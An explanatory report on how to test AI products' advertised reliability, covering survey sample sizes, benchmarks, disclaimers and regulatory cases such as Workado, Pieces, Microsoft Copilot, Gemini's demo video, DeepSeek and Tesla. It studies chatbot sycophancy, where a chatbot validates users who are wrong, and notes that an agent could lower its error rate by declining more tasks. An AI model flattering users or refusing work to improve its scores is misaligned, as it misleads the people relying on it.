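n = 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.24) ÷ 0.01 ≈ 353.

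That makes about 1,060 people for three groups. Halving the difference to be detected roughly quadruples the sample, because the difference is squared in the calculation. Detecting a rise from 30% to 35% therefore takes about 1,370 people per group. With 45 people per group, as in Singer and Jenness's comparison of descriptions, the experiment would reliably detect only a rise from 30% to about 58%. Small studies of agents can show what kinds of mistakes people make, but they will usually miss a realistic effect of a slogan.

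The figure of 353 applies if the researcher has named one main comparison in advance, such as the real page against the toned-down one. Testing all three pairs of groups makes a false positive more likely. A standard correction for this replaces 1.96 with 2.39 and raises the requirement to about 470 per group.

Using all ten bookings from each person reduces the number of people needed, but by less than tenfold, because people who skip one check tend to skip others. If the correlation between one person's decisions is 0.5, ten bookings carry as much information as about 1.8 independent ones, and each group needs about 195 people. Ten decisions from each of 35 people are equivalent to only about 64 independent decisions, but an analysis that ignored the correlation would count them as 350.

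### From paid tasks to real customers

People in an experiment may check more than they would at home, because they know someone is watching and have little else to do. If nearly everyone checks every booking, the page has little room to make a difference, which can hide a real effect. A pilot study could reveal this, and the researcher could then make checking more tedious or add time pressure. The small payments are a harder problem, because losing $2 matters much less than missing a flight.

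The company could run a more realistic version by randomly assigning new subscribers to different messages and recording the permissions, spending limits and approvals that follow. It should vary the welcome message people see after paying rather than the sales page. A bolder sales page may attract more trusting customers, so its subscribers could differ from the rest even if the page didn't change how reliable anyone thought the product was.

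To find out how many errors customers let through, a company could audit a random sample of finished tasks from each group, with the customers' consent, and tell them about any mistakes it found. This avoids planting errors in customers' real bookings, which would be unethical.

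## Testing claims and demonstrations against the product

The Courier survey compared people's beliefs with an invented test result of 68 tasks out of 100. For a real agent, someone has to run the test, and a careless test can mislead as badly as an advertisement.

### Tasks, prompts and scoring rules

Test tasks should come from the use the company advertises. For Courier, testers could ask prospective buyers of AI agents which emails, trips and purchases they would hand over, then draw tasks at random from the answers. The company's usage logs are more convenient, but they leave out jobs that customers stopped giving Courier because it kept failing.

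Ordinary users should write the test prompts. In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) tested eight systems that search legal texts before answering. Questions associated with legal experts generally led to fewer false or unsupported answers than those associated with citizens. Similarly, an engineer who knows that Courier needs a return date will supply one, and will therefore overestimate how well Courier serves a customer who forgets. If Courier asks for the missing date, the tester can answer from a prepared fact sheet, so that Courier gets the same information in every run.

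Before the first run, the testers should write down what counts as success. A flight booking might need the right dates, the right passenger and a price within budget, with no other purchases. They also need a rule for counting refusals. If Courier completes 68 of 100 tasks, gets 12 wrong and declines 20, its success rate is 68%, and its error rate is 12% of all tasks or 15% of those it attempted. The company could lower both error rates by making Courier decline more often, even if Courier completed no more tasks.

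Each task needs several runs because a language model can respond differently to the same prompt. An agent with an 80% success rate might have a 20% chance of failing each task, or it might always fail the same 20% of tasks and complete the rest. Retrying helps only in the first case. Extra runs add less information than extra tasks, though. If the correlation between runs of the same task is 0.5, three runs of each of 50 tasks give about as much information about the overall success rate as single runs of 75 tasks.

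Testers should record the date, model version, subscription and settings for every run, and use the settings that customers get by default. In tests by Huang and colleagues, changing only GPT-6 Sol's effort setting raised its pass rate by half.

### How many trials a percentage needs

Suppose Courier's maker wants to advertise that it is "98% accurate". To support this at 95% confidence, the company needs a test result that a product with an accuracy of 98% or less would achieve by luck no more than 5% of the time. If there are no failures, the number of trials n must satisfy

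0.98ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.98 ≈ 148.3.

The company therefore needs about 150 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, it needs 236, and if two fail, it needs 313. In general, n trials without a failure rule out error rates above about 3/n.

A test that allows no failures would often reject a product that its company has described honestly. A product with a true accuracy of 99% has only a 22% chance of completing 149 trials without a failure. A test of 1,000 trials that allows up to 12 failures protects buyers at least as well, and the same product would pass it about 79% of the time.

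Claims of very low error rates take far more testing to support. The Dallas company Pieces Technologies sells hospitals software that drafts summaries of patients' records. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000. Texas considered this "likely inaccurate", according to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*. By the same calculation, supporting this rate would take about 300,000 summaries without a severe error.

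Pieces had produced more than enough summaries (over 5.4 million, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*). But a summary counts as a trial only if it is checked against the patient's record. At five minutes each, 300,000 checks would take 25,000 hours. Software could check them faster, but if it missed half of the severe errors, the real rate of severe errors would be twice the measured rate.

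The rate also depends on what counts as "severe". Under the 2024 settlement, Pieces must either explain clearly what its metrics mean or have an outside auditor substantiate them. The company denied wrongdoing and told HIPAA Journal that it had stated its hallucination rate accurately. Because the case was settled, it did not establish the true rate.

### How a true figure can mislead

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right will complete a 50-step task without an error only 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 60.5% of the time, if steps fail independently. A company could truthfully advertise the agent's steps as "99% accurate", but customers who took the figure to describe completed tasks would overestimate its reliability by almost 40 percentage points. To complete 98% of such tasks without an error, the agent would need to get about 99.96% of steps right, or make roughly one mistake in 2,500 steps.

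The steps in a real task are rarely independent. An agent may notice a mistake and fix it, and so finish more tasks than the formula predicts. Mistakes may also cluster, as when an agent picks the wrong month and then books the wrong flight, hotel and car. For a given number of mistakes, clustering leaves more tasks free of errors. The formula is therefore a warning that the gap may be large, and only tests of whole tasks can show how many an agent finishes.

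One of Das and colleagues' systems combined a keyword search with GPT-5 to answer questions about the EU's data protection law. On average, 1.5% of the statements in an answer were false or unsupported, but 20.1% of answers contained at least one such statement. Answers averaged 17.9 statements, so if errors were independent, about 24% of answers would have contained at least one, which is fairly close to the observed rate.

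The researchers also applied a stricter definition that counted only statements the evidence contradicted, which gave error rates of 0.9% for statements and 10.7% for answers. The same answers therefore have four defensible error rates, ranging from 0.9% to 20.1%. Advertising the lowest rate would mislead a lawyer who wanted to know how many answers need correcting. A perception survey can show which of the four rates readers think they are getting.

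### Workado's 98%

Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate, mainly to marketers, students and other writers. According to the FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC* (2025), the company did no tests of its own on the kinds of text its customers submitted and relied on results published online by the students in Norway who had built the underlying model for an undergraduate thesis.

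| Result | What it measures | Kind of text |
|---|---|---|
| 98.3% | Accuracy claimed by Workado | Academic |
| 74.5% | Share of all texts classified correctly, in the developers' best result | Non-academic, by people and AI |
| 53.2% | Share of AI-written texts recognised as AI-written | Non-academic |

The students had trained the model on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. Workado nevertheless claimed that the training material included blog posts and Wikipedia entries, and that the tool could recognise text from other AI models, including Claude and Bard. Testing the tool on a few hundred blog posts written by people and by those models would have been easy and much more relevant.

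When the FTC announced the case, it described 53% as the tool's accuracy on general-purpose content, and an official said the tool "did no better than a coin toss". The complaint's figures don't support this description, because the 53.2% covers only AI-written texts. If half the texts in the test were AI-written, and both non-academic figures (74.5% overall and 53.2% for AI-written texts) came from that test, the tool correctly cleared about 96% of human texts (2 × 74.5 − 53.2), compared with 50% for a coin toss. The 96% matters most to a student afraid of a false accusation, while a teacher looking for AI-written essays would care more about the 53%. Neither figure would justify telling marketers that the tool was 98% accurate.

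Workado settled with the FTC, whose final order, from August 2025, bars the company from making claims about how well its detection products work unless it already has reliable evidence for those claims. Workado must also keep that evidence.

### Legal research tools sold as free of hallucinations

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known independent audit of an AI reliability claim, though it is now mainly of historical interest. In 2024, it tested three research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which dominate American legal research. Both companies had suggested that their tools avoided hallucinations by answering from a database of real legal documents.

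The researchers wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before testing, so they could not pick the ones that made the tools look worst. The questions covered general legal research, differences between courts, facts about particular cases and users' mistaken assumptions. The researchers scored every answer by hand, counting it as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. Another scorer, who had not seen the original labels, re-scored 48 answers and agreed with 85.4% of the labels.

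The tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions. LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI did best, with 65% of its answers accurate. Westlaw's tool hallucinated on a third of the questions, partly because its answers were the longest and so had more room for mistakes. Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated much less often than Westlaw's tool, but gave incomplete answers or none to 62% of the questions. About half of its complete answers contained hallucinations, so its overall rate made it look more reliable than it was when it gave a complete answer.

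LexisNexis had promised "linked hallucination-free legal citations", which was true in the narrow sense that the links led to real documents. When Magesh and colleagues asked about the opinions of Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, Lexis+ AI linked to a real case that a different judge had decided. This answer would have passed a test that checked only whether each cited case existed. Lawyers also need to know whether the case supports the point, so the researchers' rule is closer to what a reasonable buyer would care about.

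These figures describe products from March to May 2024 and are weak evidence about the tools on sale in late 2026. LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026) calls the audit outdated and argues that legal tools now hallucinate much less. It also reports that LexisNexis retitled a blog post to describe its citations as "trustworthy" instead of "hallucination-free", though the web address still contains the old phrase. One lawyer who had cited the original post to explain errors in a court filing was fined $3,500.

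No public retest has covered the same products. The closest is a test by Vals AI, a benchmarking company, that used 200 American legal research questions. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* points out that the market leaders were absent. ChatGPT and three smaller legal products scored within four points of each other, according to LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part and then did not want its results made public. If vendors can withdraw after seeing their scores, the published results will tend to make the industry's products look better than they are.

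Court cases can't show how often AI tools hallucinate, because nobody knows how many filings used AI without a problem. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a public list of 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. The increase could reflect more use, closer checking by judges or worse tools.

### Users who feel more productive

Companies often use customer surveys as a cheaper substitute for testing the product. Microsoft's website claimed that 67%, 70% and 75% of users "say they are more productive" with Microsoft 365 Copilot, its AI assistant for office work, depending on how many weeks they had used it. The figures came from a survey of 885 users at business customers. The National Advertising Division's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) found that the survey measured perceived productivity and did not support an objective claim about productivity. It recommended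 that Microsoft drop the claim or explain its basis.

Microsoft's objection was reasonable, because the sentence reported only what users "say", and the survey showed that they had said it. The division thought the precise percentages and time periods still made the claim sound like a measured result. It based this view on its own reading of the page rather than on a survey of buyers.

The division made a stronger point about the survey's limits when it noted that people know Copilot is supposed to make them productive, which may bias their answers. In the word-puzzle experiment by Kosch and colleagues, people believed they had done better with an AI that did nothing. The rise from 67% to 75% is also weak evidence that Copilot becomes more useful with practice, because people who found it useless may have stopped using it before the tenth week.

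To support a productivity claim, Microsoft could have given Copilot to a random half of a group of employees and compared how long each half took to finish the same work. It would have needed to score the quality of the work too, since a faster draft saves no time if a colleague has to rewrite it. Microsoft had also claimed that users completed everyday tasks 29% faster, but it withdrew that claim during the inquiry, so the division did not judge the evidence for it.

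Usage records were more helpful to Microsoft on document length. Copilot could summarise documents of up to about 80,000 words and rewrite up to about 3,000, but the main claims did not mention these limits. The records showed that oversized files caused very few failed or cut-off results, and the division accepted that the limits did not affect how customers used Copilot. This is good evidence about existing customers, though some of them may have learned to avoid large files.

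The division also accepted Microsoft's product demonstrations as support for claims that Copilot can summarise documents and draft text. One genuine demonstration is enough to show that a product can do something, but it is very poor evidence of how often the product succeeds.

### What a demonstration proves

The main American rule on faked demonstrations comes from *FTC v. Colgate-Palmolive* (1965), a Supreme Court case about a television commercial for Rapid Shave shaving cream. To demonstrate the cream's moisturising power, the commercial appeared to show someone shaving sandpaper moments after applying the cream. The "sandpaper" was loose sand on plexiglass. The cream could soften real sandpaper of that type, but only after about 80 minutes.

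The company argued that real sandpaper looked like plain paper on television. The Court held that using an undisclosed mock-up as proof was deceptive even if the product could do what the commercial showed, because viewers thought they were seeing the test for themselves. The Court said advertisers could still use mashed potato in place of ice cream under hot studio lights, as long as they did not present the potato's appearance as proof of the ice cream's quality.

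By this reasoning, Courier's maker could use a mock-up to show what the app looks like. If a narrator said "watch Courier book this trip", the company would have to show the screen from a real booking or disclose that it was a mock-up. The rule does not directly cover a real booking that the company picked from twenty attempts. A complaint about that would have to rely on the video's net impression and show that viewers took the booking as typical.

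Google's launch video for its Gemini model, released in December 2023, raised several of these problems. It appeared to show Gemini talking with a person while watching them draw, gesture and perform a sleight-of-hand trick. Google disclosed at the start of the video that it had shortened the sequences, but according to Kelley Drye's *Google Unlists Gemini Video After NAD Inquiry*, viewers had to click "more" below the video to learn that it had also reduced the delays and shortened Gemini's answers. Google's blog post about making the video showed that the company had prompted Gemini with still images and written text. The prompt for rock, paper, scissors included a hint that it was a game.

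Google unlisted its Gemini demonstration video after the National Advertising Division opened an inquiry, according to the division's parent organisation in *Following National Advertising Division Inquiry, Google Voluntarily Unlists Video Demonstrating Google Gemini* (2024). The outcome therefore doesn't show how the division would have ruled or how many viewers believed that Gemini was responding to live video.

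Publishing only the best attempt can remove nearly all the information about reliability from a demonstration. Suppose a viewer wonders whether an agent succeeds 90% or 30% of the time. If the company films one attempt and publishes it regardless of the result, a success is three times as likely from the better agent. If the company films up to ten attempts and publishes a successful one, the worse agent will still produce a successful video 97% of the time (1 − 0.7¹⁰), compared with almost 100% for the better one, so the video barely helps the viewer tell them apart. The viewer may still react as if it showed an ordinary attempt.

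Choosing easy prompts has a similar effect across tasks. An agent may always book a direct flight correctly but usually fail when the trip has two stops. A video of it booking the direct flight would then mislead people even if the company had filmed only one attempt.

Cuts in a demonstration video can make a product look more reliable by hiding failed attempts, corrections by staff or requests for the user's help. Speeding up the video mainly affects how long people think the task takes. If a 12-minute booking lasts two minutes on screen, a customer who could make the booking in eight minutes may wrongly expect to save time. A "sped up" label would correct that mistake but not the impression of reliability created by the cuts. The company could correct that impression by choosing the tasks before filming, publishing the first attempt at each and stating how many succeeded.

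### Products that change after the claim

A company must have evidence for a claim when it makes it, so a later improvement can't justify an earlier exaggeration. This applies to advertising features before they are released. In *AI Is Amazing. Your Ads About It Still Have to Be True*, Mon advises companies to separate what customers can use now from what is still to come. Mon's example is Apple's iPhone 16 launch, whose promotion included a video of a version of Siri that buyers could not yet use.

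Newer versions of a product are not always more reliable. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave the same 92 legal drafting prompts to eight models that had been ChatGPT's free default at different times. The share of citations that were invented or mismatched fell from about 25% with early GPT-3.5 models to 1.23% with a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1. All of these models are now old, but the rise shows that a company can't assume this year's product is at least as accurate as last year's.

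A reliability claim should include a date and a version, and the company should repeat the test whenever it changes the model. Some tasks should stay the same so that results are comparable, and others should be new because developers may have fixed the specific failures the old tasks exposed.

A company needs a large test to support a claim like "even more reliable." If it tests each version on a separate set of tasks, it needs about 900 tasks per version to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in the success rate from 80% to 85%. Testing both versions on the same tasks usually requires fewer, because differences in task difficulty largely cancel out.

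Critics also have to act quickly, because tests of today's Courier are weak evidence about an advertisement from last spring, and the old version may no longer be available. Anyone planning a complaint should save the advertisement and record what the product does in the same week.

### Whether benchmark scores can support everyday claims

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a common scoring method. Its advantages over a company's private tests are that outsiders often choose the tasks and buyers can compare rival products on the same terms. The National Advertising Division prefers industry-standard tests for these reasons, although it acknowledges in its Copilot decision that new technologies may not have them and that it sometimes accepts a company's own tests. In either case, it expects the test conditions to match ordinary use and the results to fit the claim.

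A benchmark score supports a claim like "handles your everyday tasks" only to the extent that the benchmark resembles those tasks. Workado's tool scored 98.3% in a test on one kind of text, and the company presented that score as the tool's accuracy on another kind.

The mix of tasks matters even when the subject is right. Suppose Courier succeeds on 95% of reminders and 65% of bookings. On a benchmark with equal numbers of each, it would score 80%. A customer who uses it for nine bookings to every reminder would see it succeed 68% of the time. The company could solve this by publishing a separate score for each kind of task.

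Other differences are harder to adjust for. Benchmark prompts are often clearer than customers' requests, and test websites may not block agents or change their prices. Companies may test a more expensive setting than the one they sell. The training data may also include some of the answers.

The most direct solution is to test Courier on a few hundred tasks from real customers as well as on the benchmark. If Courier scored 80% on the benchmark and 68% on customers' tasks, and the gap stayed at about 12 points through several updates, a higher benchmark score would be decent evidence that the product had improved. The company could then use the benchmark to support the claim "more reliable than our last version", but it would still need the customers' tasks to support a claim about how often Courier succeeds.

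## Whether disclaimers and warnings correct the impression

A company accused of overstating its product's reliability often replies that it told customers the product can make mistakes or needs supervision. Apple has relied on a footnote, and Tesla on notices telling drivers to supervise the car. This is a good defense if customers noticed the disclaimer and it changed how they understood the advertisement, both of which a survey can test.

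### What the law requires of a disclosure

A disclosure must be clear, conspicuous and near the claim it qualifies, and it can't contradict the main message. An advertisement for an agent that "books your flights" can add that it covers only three airlines, because this narrows a claim that is still true. But a note advising customers to check their bookings can't correct an advertisement that says "never check a booking again". In *Removatron v. FTC* (1989), a case about a hair-removal machine, the federal appeals court in Boston held that a disclaimer must be prominent and clear enough to change the claim's apparent meaning.

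Sayyed criticises much of the FTC's 2026 proposal on AI accuracy but accepts that a disclaimer buried in the terms of service is inadequate and that a disclosure must be proportionate to the expectations it has to correct. The proposal requires disclaimers to be "similarly persistent and prominent". If the hypothetical agent Courier's slogan, "Hand it over and move on", appeared in every advertisement, a single warning on the sign-up form would probably not meet this requirement.

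Correct information elsewhere on its website may not protect a company in other kinds of cases either. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) cites *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, although another part of its website had the correct information.

### Adding groups that see no disclaimer

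Suppose the bottom of Courier's page says, "Courier can make mistakes. Check important results." In the earlier survey, both the real page and the control page would have included this line. To test the disclaimer, the researcher adds two groups who see the same pages without it. These invented figures show the share of each group who think the company says nobody needs to check Courier's work:

| Main line on the page | Without the disclaimer | With the disclaimer | Reduction |
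|---|---|---|---|
| "Hand it over and move on" | 50% | 46% | 4 points |
| "Hand it your everyday tasks" | 38% | 28% | 10 points |

If the disclaimer had corrected the slogan, the rate would have been about 28%, as it was for the plainer page with the same disclaimer. It was 46%, 18 points higher. Courier's maker could cite the 4-point reduction as evidence that the disclaimer had some effect, but not that it left readers with an accurate impression.

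The larger reduction on the plainer page suggests that people understand the disclaimer but discount it when the slogan contradicts it. But with 400 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the 4-point reduction runs from about −3 to 11 points. The difference between the two reductions could easily be due to chance, and the researcher would need a larger sample to support this explanation.

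Asking people whether a disclaimer influenced them is a poor substitute for these extra groups. In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) had 52 people read short passages of advice and rate the disclaimer's influence on a five-point scale. The average rating was between 3.23 and 3.40 for passages with a disclaimer, depending on its position and format, and 3.12 for passages without one. Todkar also reports that some people took disclaimers about AI as a sign of honesty, which made them more confident in the information. That could be a problem for companies trying to warn their customers, but the evidence for it here is a few written comments.

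A disclaimer can change what people think the message says, how reliable they believe the product is, or how much they check its work, but changing one doesn't guarantee changing the others. A reader might correctly report that Courier's maker recommends checking, still expect 97 of 100 tasks to go right, and check nothing. Singer and Jenness's two groups of drivers behaved differently even though both received the same main safety warnings.

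Most experiments on AI warnings measure trust, belief in particular answers or willingness to follow advice, and few measure what people come to believe from an advertisement. Nearly all of the 18 studies in Blanchard and colleagues' review measured reliance, but only six examined whether people verified the AI's answers.

### Warning labels on a flattering chatbot

One of the largest experiments on AI warnings concerns sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter its users and agree with them even when they are wrong. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports results from 2,610 people who each discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to treat the user's behaviour as reasonable and justified. The researchers registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance.

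Each person saw one of four versions of the chat window. One had no label, and another had a banner saying only that the chatbot was AI, not human. A stronger banner added, "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." The strongest also said that this behavior had been shown to harm people's relationships and well-being. The banner stayed on screen throughout the conversation.

The plain AI label had no detectable effect. The table shows the effects of the two stronger labels compared with no label, in standard deviations.

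| Outcome | Sycophancy label | Sycophancy label plus harms |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Perceived objectivity | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Belief that one was in the right | −0.08 (not significant) | −0.09 (not significant) |
| Intention to repair the conflict | +0.06 (not significant) | −0.01 (not significant) |

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues conclude that the labels changed how people saw the chatbot without reliably reducing its influence on them. The contrast between these two results is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The effects on people's belief that they were in the right were almost as large as the effects on perceived objectivity, although only the effects on objectivity were significant. The researchers had set 0.15 in advance as the smallest effect that would matter, and the confidence intervals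 for this belief include reductions of up to 0.19 and 0.20, so the results don't rule out a meaningful reduction. The evidence that labels don't help is better for people's intention to repair the conflict, where the interval for the strongest label rules out an improvement of more than 0.09.

The study is a good reason not to treat lower trust scores as proof that a warning works, and this also applies to warnings about reliability. It also suggests that telling people they are using AI, as some laws require, does little by itself. Even the labels that described the fault had small effects.

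The results for influence are harder to apply to reliability. Sycophancy affects how people judge their own behaviour, and they cannot easily look up whether they were in the right, but someone warned that Courier gets dates wrong can check the booking. A reliability warning could therefore be useful even if it left people's trust unchanged, provided it made them check. However, people have seen "can make mistakes" under so many chat windows that they may no longer notice it, whereas a sycophancy label is still unusual. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues asked whether notices about mistakes are similarly limited, but did not test one.

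### Experiments on "can make mistakes" notices

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested a warning that ChatGPT has used, "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." In the experiment, 186 medical students diagnosed three ambiguous cases and then read advice, attributed to ChatGPT, in favor of the other diagnosis. Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% without it.

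The paper's title overstates this result. The students were already ignoring most of the advice, so the warning had little room to reduce their reliance on it. The confidence interval is also wide enough that the warning could have changed the 15.3% to anything from about 8% to 32%. The experiment did not measure over-reliance, because the researchers designed every case to fit both diagnoses and following the advice was therefore not clearly a mistake.

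A similar notice did help in *Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024). Each of the 419 participants rated the accuracy of 18 chatbot answers, a third of them genuine and the rest containing minor or major fabrications. Half the participants saw a notice that the responses "may contain inaccurate information about people, places, or facts". The notice lowered belief in the fabricated answers without significantly lowering belief in the genuine ones. But the effect was small, and people whose only task is to judge answers are probably more alert than customers trying to book a flight. The experiment also didn't measure whether anyone would have checked an answer.

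*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) provides the best evidence that a general notice can reduce over-reliance. In the study, 400 people answered two difficult logic questions from the American law school admission test and counted the contents of jars in two photographs. They then saw advice from GPT-4o and could change their answers. The researchers had arranged for the advice on the logic questions to be wrong about half the time. For some participants, the advice ended with a reminder to verify it and adapt it to the problem.

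On the logic questions, people who saw the reminder followed 44% of the wrong advice they disagreed with, compared with 56% of people who saw no reminder. They also followed slightly more of the correct advice (71% compared with 66%). The ratio of the correct-advice rate to the wrong-advice rate rose from 1.17 to 1.62 (p = 0.04), but it did not improve significantly for the jars. The logic result is encouraging but tentative, because it only just reached significance and the researchers tested three interventions on several measures. The researchers also told participants not to consult outside sources, so they could only "verify" advice by thinking again.

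Bo and colleagues warn that a fixed notice may stop working as users get used to it. Their participants each saw the notice only four times. In Anthropic's test of manual approvals, people caught fewer dangerous commands later in a session, which suggests the concern is justified. An experiment on Courier's disclaimer should therefore last for weeks.

Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, report mixed results for disclaimers on medical advice. Their survey can't isolate the disclaimers' effect because each of the 15 scenarios contained different advice and the disclaimers varied in wording. In one scenario with a disclaimer, 88.7% of the 115 respondents said they would seek a second opinion, but the advice in that scenario was that heartburn is never dangerous, which may have alarmed people more than the disclaimer did.

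### Saying where or how often the system fails

The warning "can make mistakes" applies equally to an agent that fails once in a thousand tasks and one that fails once in three, so it doesn't help a customer decide whether to check the agent's work. More specific information should be more useful, and the limited evidence mostly supports this.

Blanchard and colleagues conclude that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the approaches they reviewed. They consider descriptions of where a system tends to fail more promising. They cite work by Cabrera and colleagues in which such descriptions helped people catch errors and rely on AI more appropriately in three kinds of task. For Courier, such a description might be, "Courier often misses changes to flight times. Check them the day before you travel."

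People also have to take in the information. In the follow-up by Kloft and colleagues, a negative description lowered expectations much more when people first had to answer questions about it. A company that wanted customers to understand Courier's limits could ask a question or two about them at sign-up.

Making answers easier to check may work better than warning about errors. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), an experiment with 308 people, adding sources to answers reduced reliance on wrong answers and increased reliance on correct ones. Explanations increased reliance on correct and wrong answers alike.

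An accuracy figure can raise reliance as well as lower it. *Human Response to an AI-Based Decision Support System* (2022) cites earlier research in which describing a system as accurate made people rely on it more, up to a point. Seeing it give correct recommendations had a larger effect. Whether a figure raises or lowers reliance probably depends on what people expected. "Courier completed 68 of 100 tasks in our tests" would lower the estimates of the survey respondents who had guessed 85 and raise the estimate of someone who had guessed 50. Both changes would be improvements if the figure was correct and covered the tasks customers give Courier.

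A separate probability for each answer could help more than an overall figure, because it shows people which answers to doubt. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) compared several kinds of support on a reasoning task. People who saw these probabilities recovered from 37.5% of the AI's wrong predictions, compared with 16.2% for people who saw explanations written by a language model. But they also agreed with fewer of its correct predictions (75.8% compared with 84.2%), and overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the kinds of support.

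### Italy's case over DeepSeek's warnings

Regulators have started to require clearer warnings without testing how well people understand them. In April 2025, Italy's competition authority, AGCM, opened a case against the Chinese AI company DeepSeek for telling users too little about hallucinations. DeepSeek's chat page had a notice that its output was "for reference only", but the notice was in English even when users wrote in Italian.

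DeepSeek offered to replace its existing warning with a permanent banner in Italian under the text box. In a translation by GALA, an alliance of advertising lawyers, the banner reads, "Always verify the accuracy of the responses, which may contain inaccuracies". Similar warnings would appear at registration and in answers about sensitive subjects such as medicine, law and finance. DeepSeek also promised to translate its terms of service and to work on reducing hallucinations.

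The authority accepted these commitments in December 2025 and closed the case without finding that DeepSeek had broken the law. The commitments are binding, and the authority can fine the company between €10,000 and €10 million for failing to keep them (AGCM, 2025). It closed cases against Mistral, a French AI company, and the chatbot service NOVA AI on similar terms (*The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on "hallucination" risks*, 2026).

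AGCM called the new banner effective because it is in Italian, is visually prominent and links to the terms of service. It also thought the word "always" and the explicit mention of inaccuracies made the message stronger. These are sensible reasons to expect improvement, and Italian speakers are more likely to understand a notice in Italian. But the decision cites no survey or experiment on what users understood from either notice, or on whether they checked more answers.

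According to a document from Italy's communications regulator, AGCOM, the competition authority's theory in the Mistral case was that without adequate warning, people would choose the service wrongly believing they could fully rely on its results. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to see the chat page with the old notice, the new banner or no notice, then asking them how many of 100 answers they expect to be correct.

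The case is also a limited precedent for advertising. DeepSeek told the authority that it had run no advertising campaigns in Italy, so the dispute was about missing information. A banner that is adequate for supplying missing information may fail when it has to contradict a slogan like "Hand it over and move on".

### When warnings cause underuse

A warning can also make people reject good work. Another intervention in Bo and colleagues' experiment gave people the reasoning behind the advice but left them to work out the answer. On the jar task, this reduced the share who moved at all towards helpful advice from 91% to 67%. The simple reminder to verify caused no significant drop of this kind, so the risk seems to depend on how much extra effort or doubt the intervention creates.

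Under-reliance can be a problem even without heavy warnings. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied teams answering questions with AI help. The teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities to benefit from correct advice, and wrong advice misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had started with the right answer. The percentages have different denominators, so they don't show which mistake happened more often, but a company's customers may trust AI too little as well as too much.

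Experiments in which the AI is often wrong can make warnings look more useful than they would be in practice. Suppose a warning leads people to reject an extra 30% of wrong results and an extra 10% of correct ones. If half of all results are wrong, as in the logic questions, the warning stops 15 errors per 100 results but makes people reject 5 correct ones. If only 5% are wrong, it stops 1.5 errors but makes people reject 9.5 correct results. The warning could still be worthwhile for rent payments, where an error is expensive, but probably not for restaurant suggestions.

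A warning that prompts a quick check is less likely to make people waste correct results than one that makes them distrust the product in general, because a customer who checks a correct booking can still use it. Researchers should therefore count the correct results people discard or redo, as well as the errors they catch. They should also retest the warning when the product improves, since wording that suits an agent with a 30% error rate may put people off one with a 1% error rate.

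## What evidence decided the AI marketing cases

Few courts or regulators have had to decide how reliable an AI product's advertising made it seem. California's case against Tesla went to a hearing and ended with findings of fact. Most other recent cases ended in a settlement or a recommendation, so the accounts in them of what the product did and what buyers believed remain largely untested.

| Case | Disputed message | Status of the facts |
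|---|---|---|
| California DMV v. Tesla | The car can drive itself | Found after a hearing; Tesla has sued to overturn the ruling |
| Tesla buyers' class action | The car has the hardware for full self-driving | Alleged; a court has certified a class |
| National Advertising Division on Apple | New AI features are "Available Now" | Decided by an industry body without a trial |
| *Landsheft v. Apple* | New iPhones come with a much better Siri | Alleged, then settled |
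| FTC and DoNotPay | The software does a lawyer's work | Alleged, then settled |
| FTC and Air AI, FTC and Growth Cave | The software does the work and the buyer earns money | Alleged |

### Two names before a California judge

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) licenses companies that make and sell cars in the state, and it can suspend those licences over misleading advertising. It accused Tesla of misleading buyers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", and objected to a statement on Tesla's website that the system was designed to make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". An administrative law judge heard the case over five days in July 2025 and ruled against Tesla that November. The DMV adopted the judge's findings on December 16, according to its *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025).

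The cars had Level 2 systems, which need a supervising driver, so they could not drive themselves when the advertisements ran. Nobody had to count how often Autopilot made a mistake, because even a Level 2 system that almost never failed would not have made the website's statement true.

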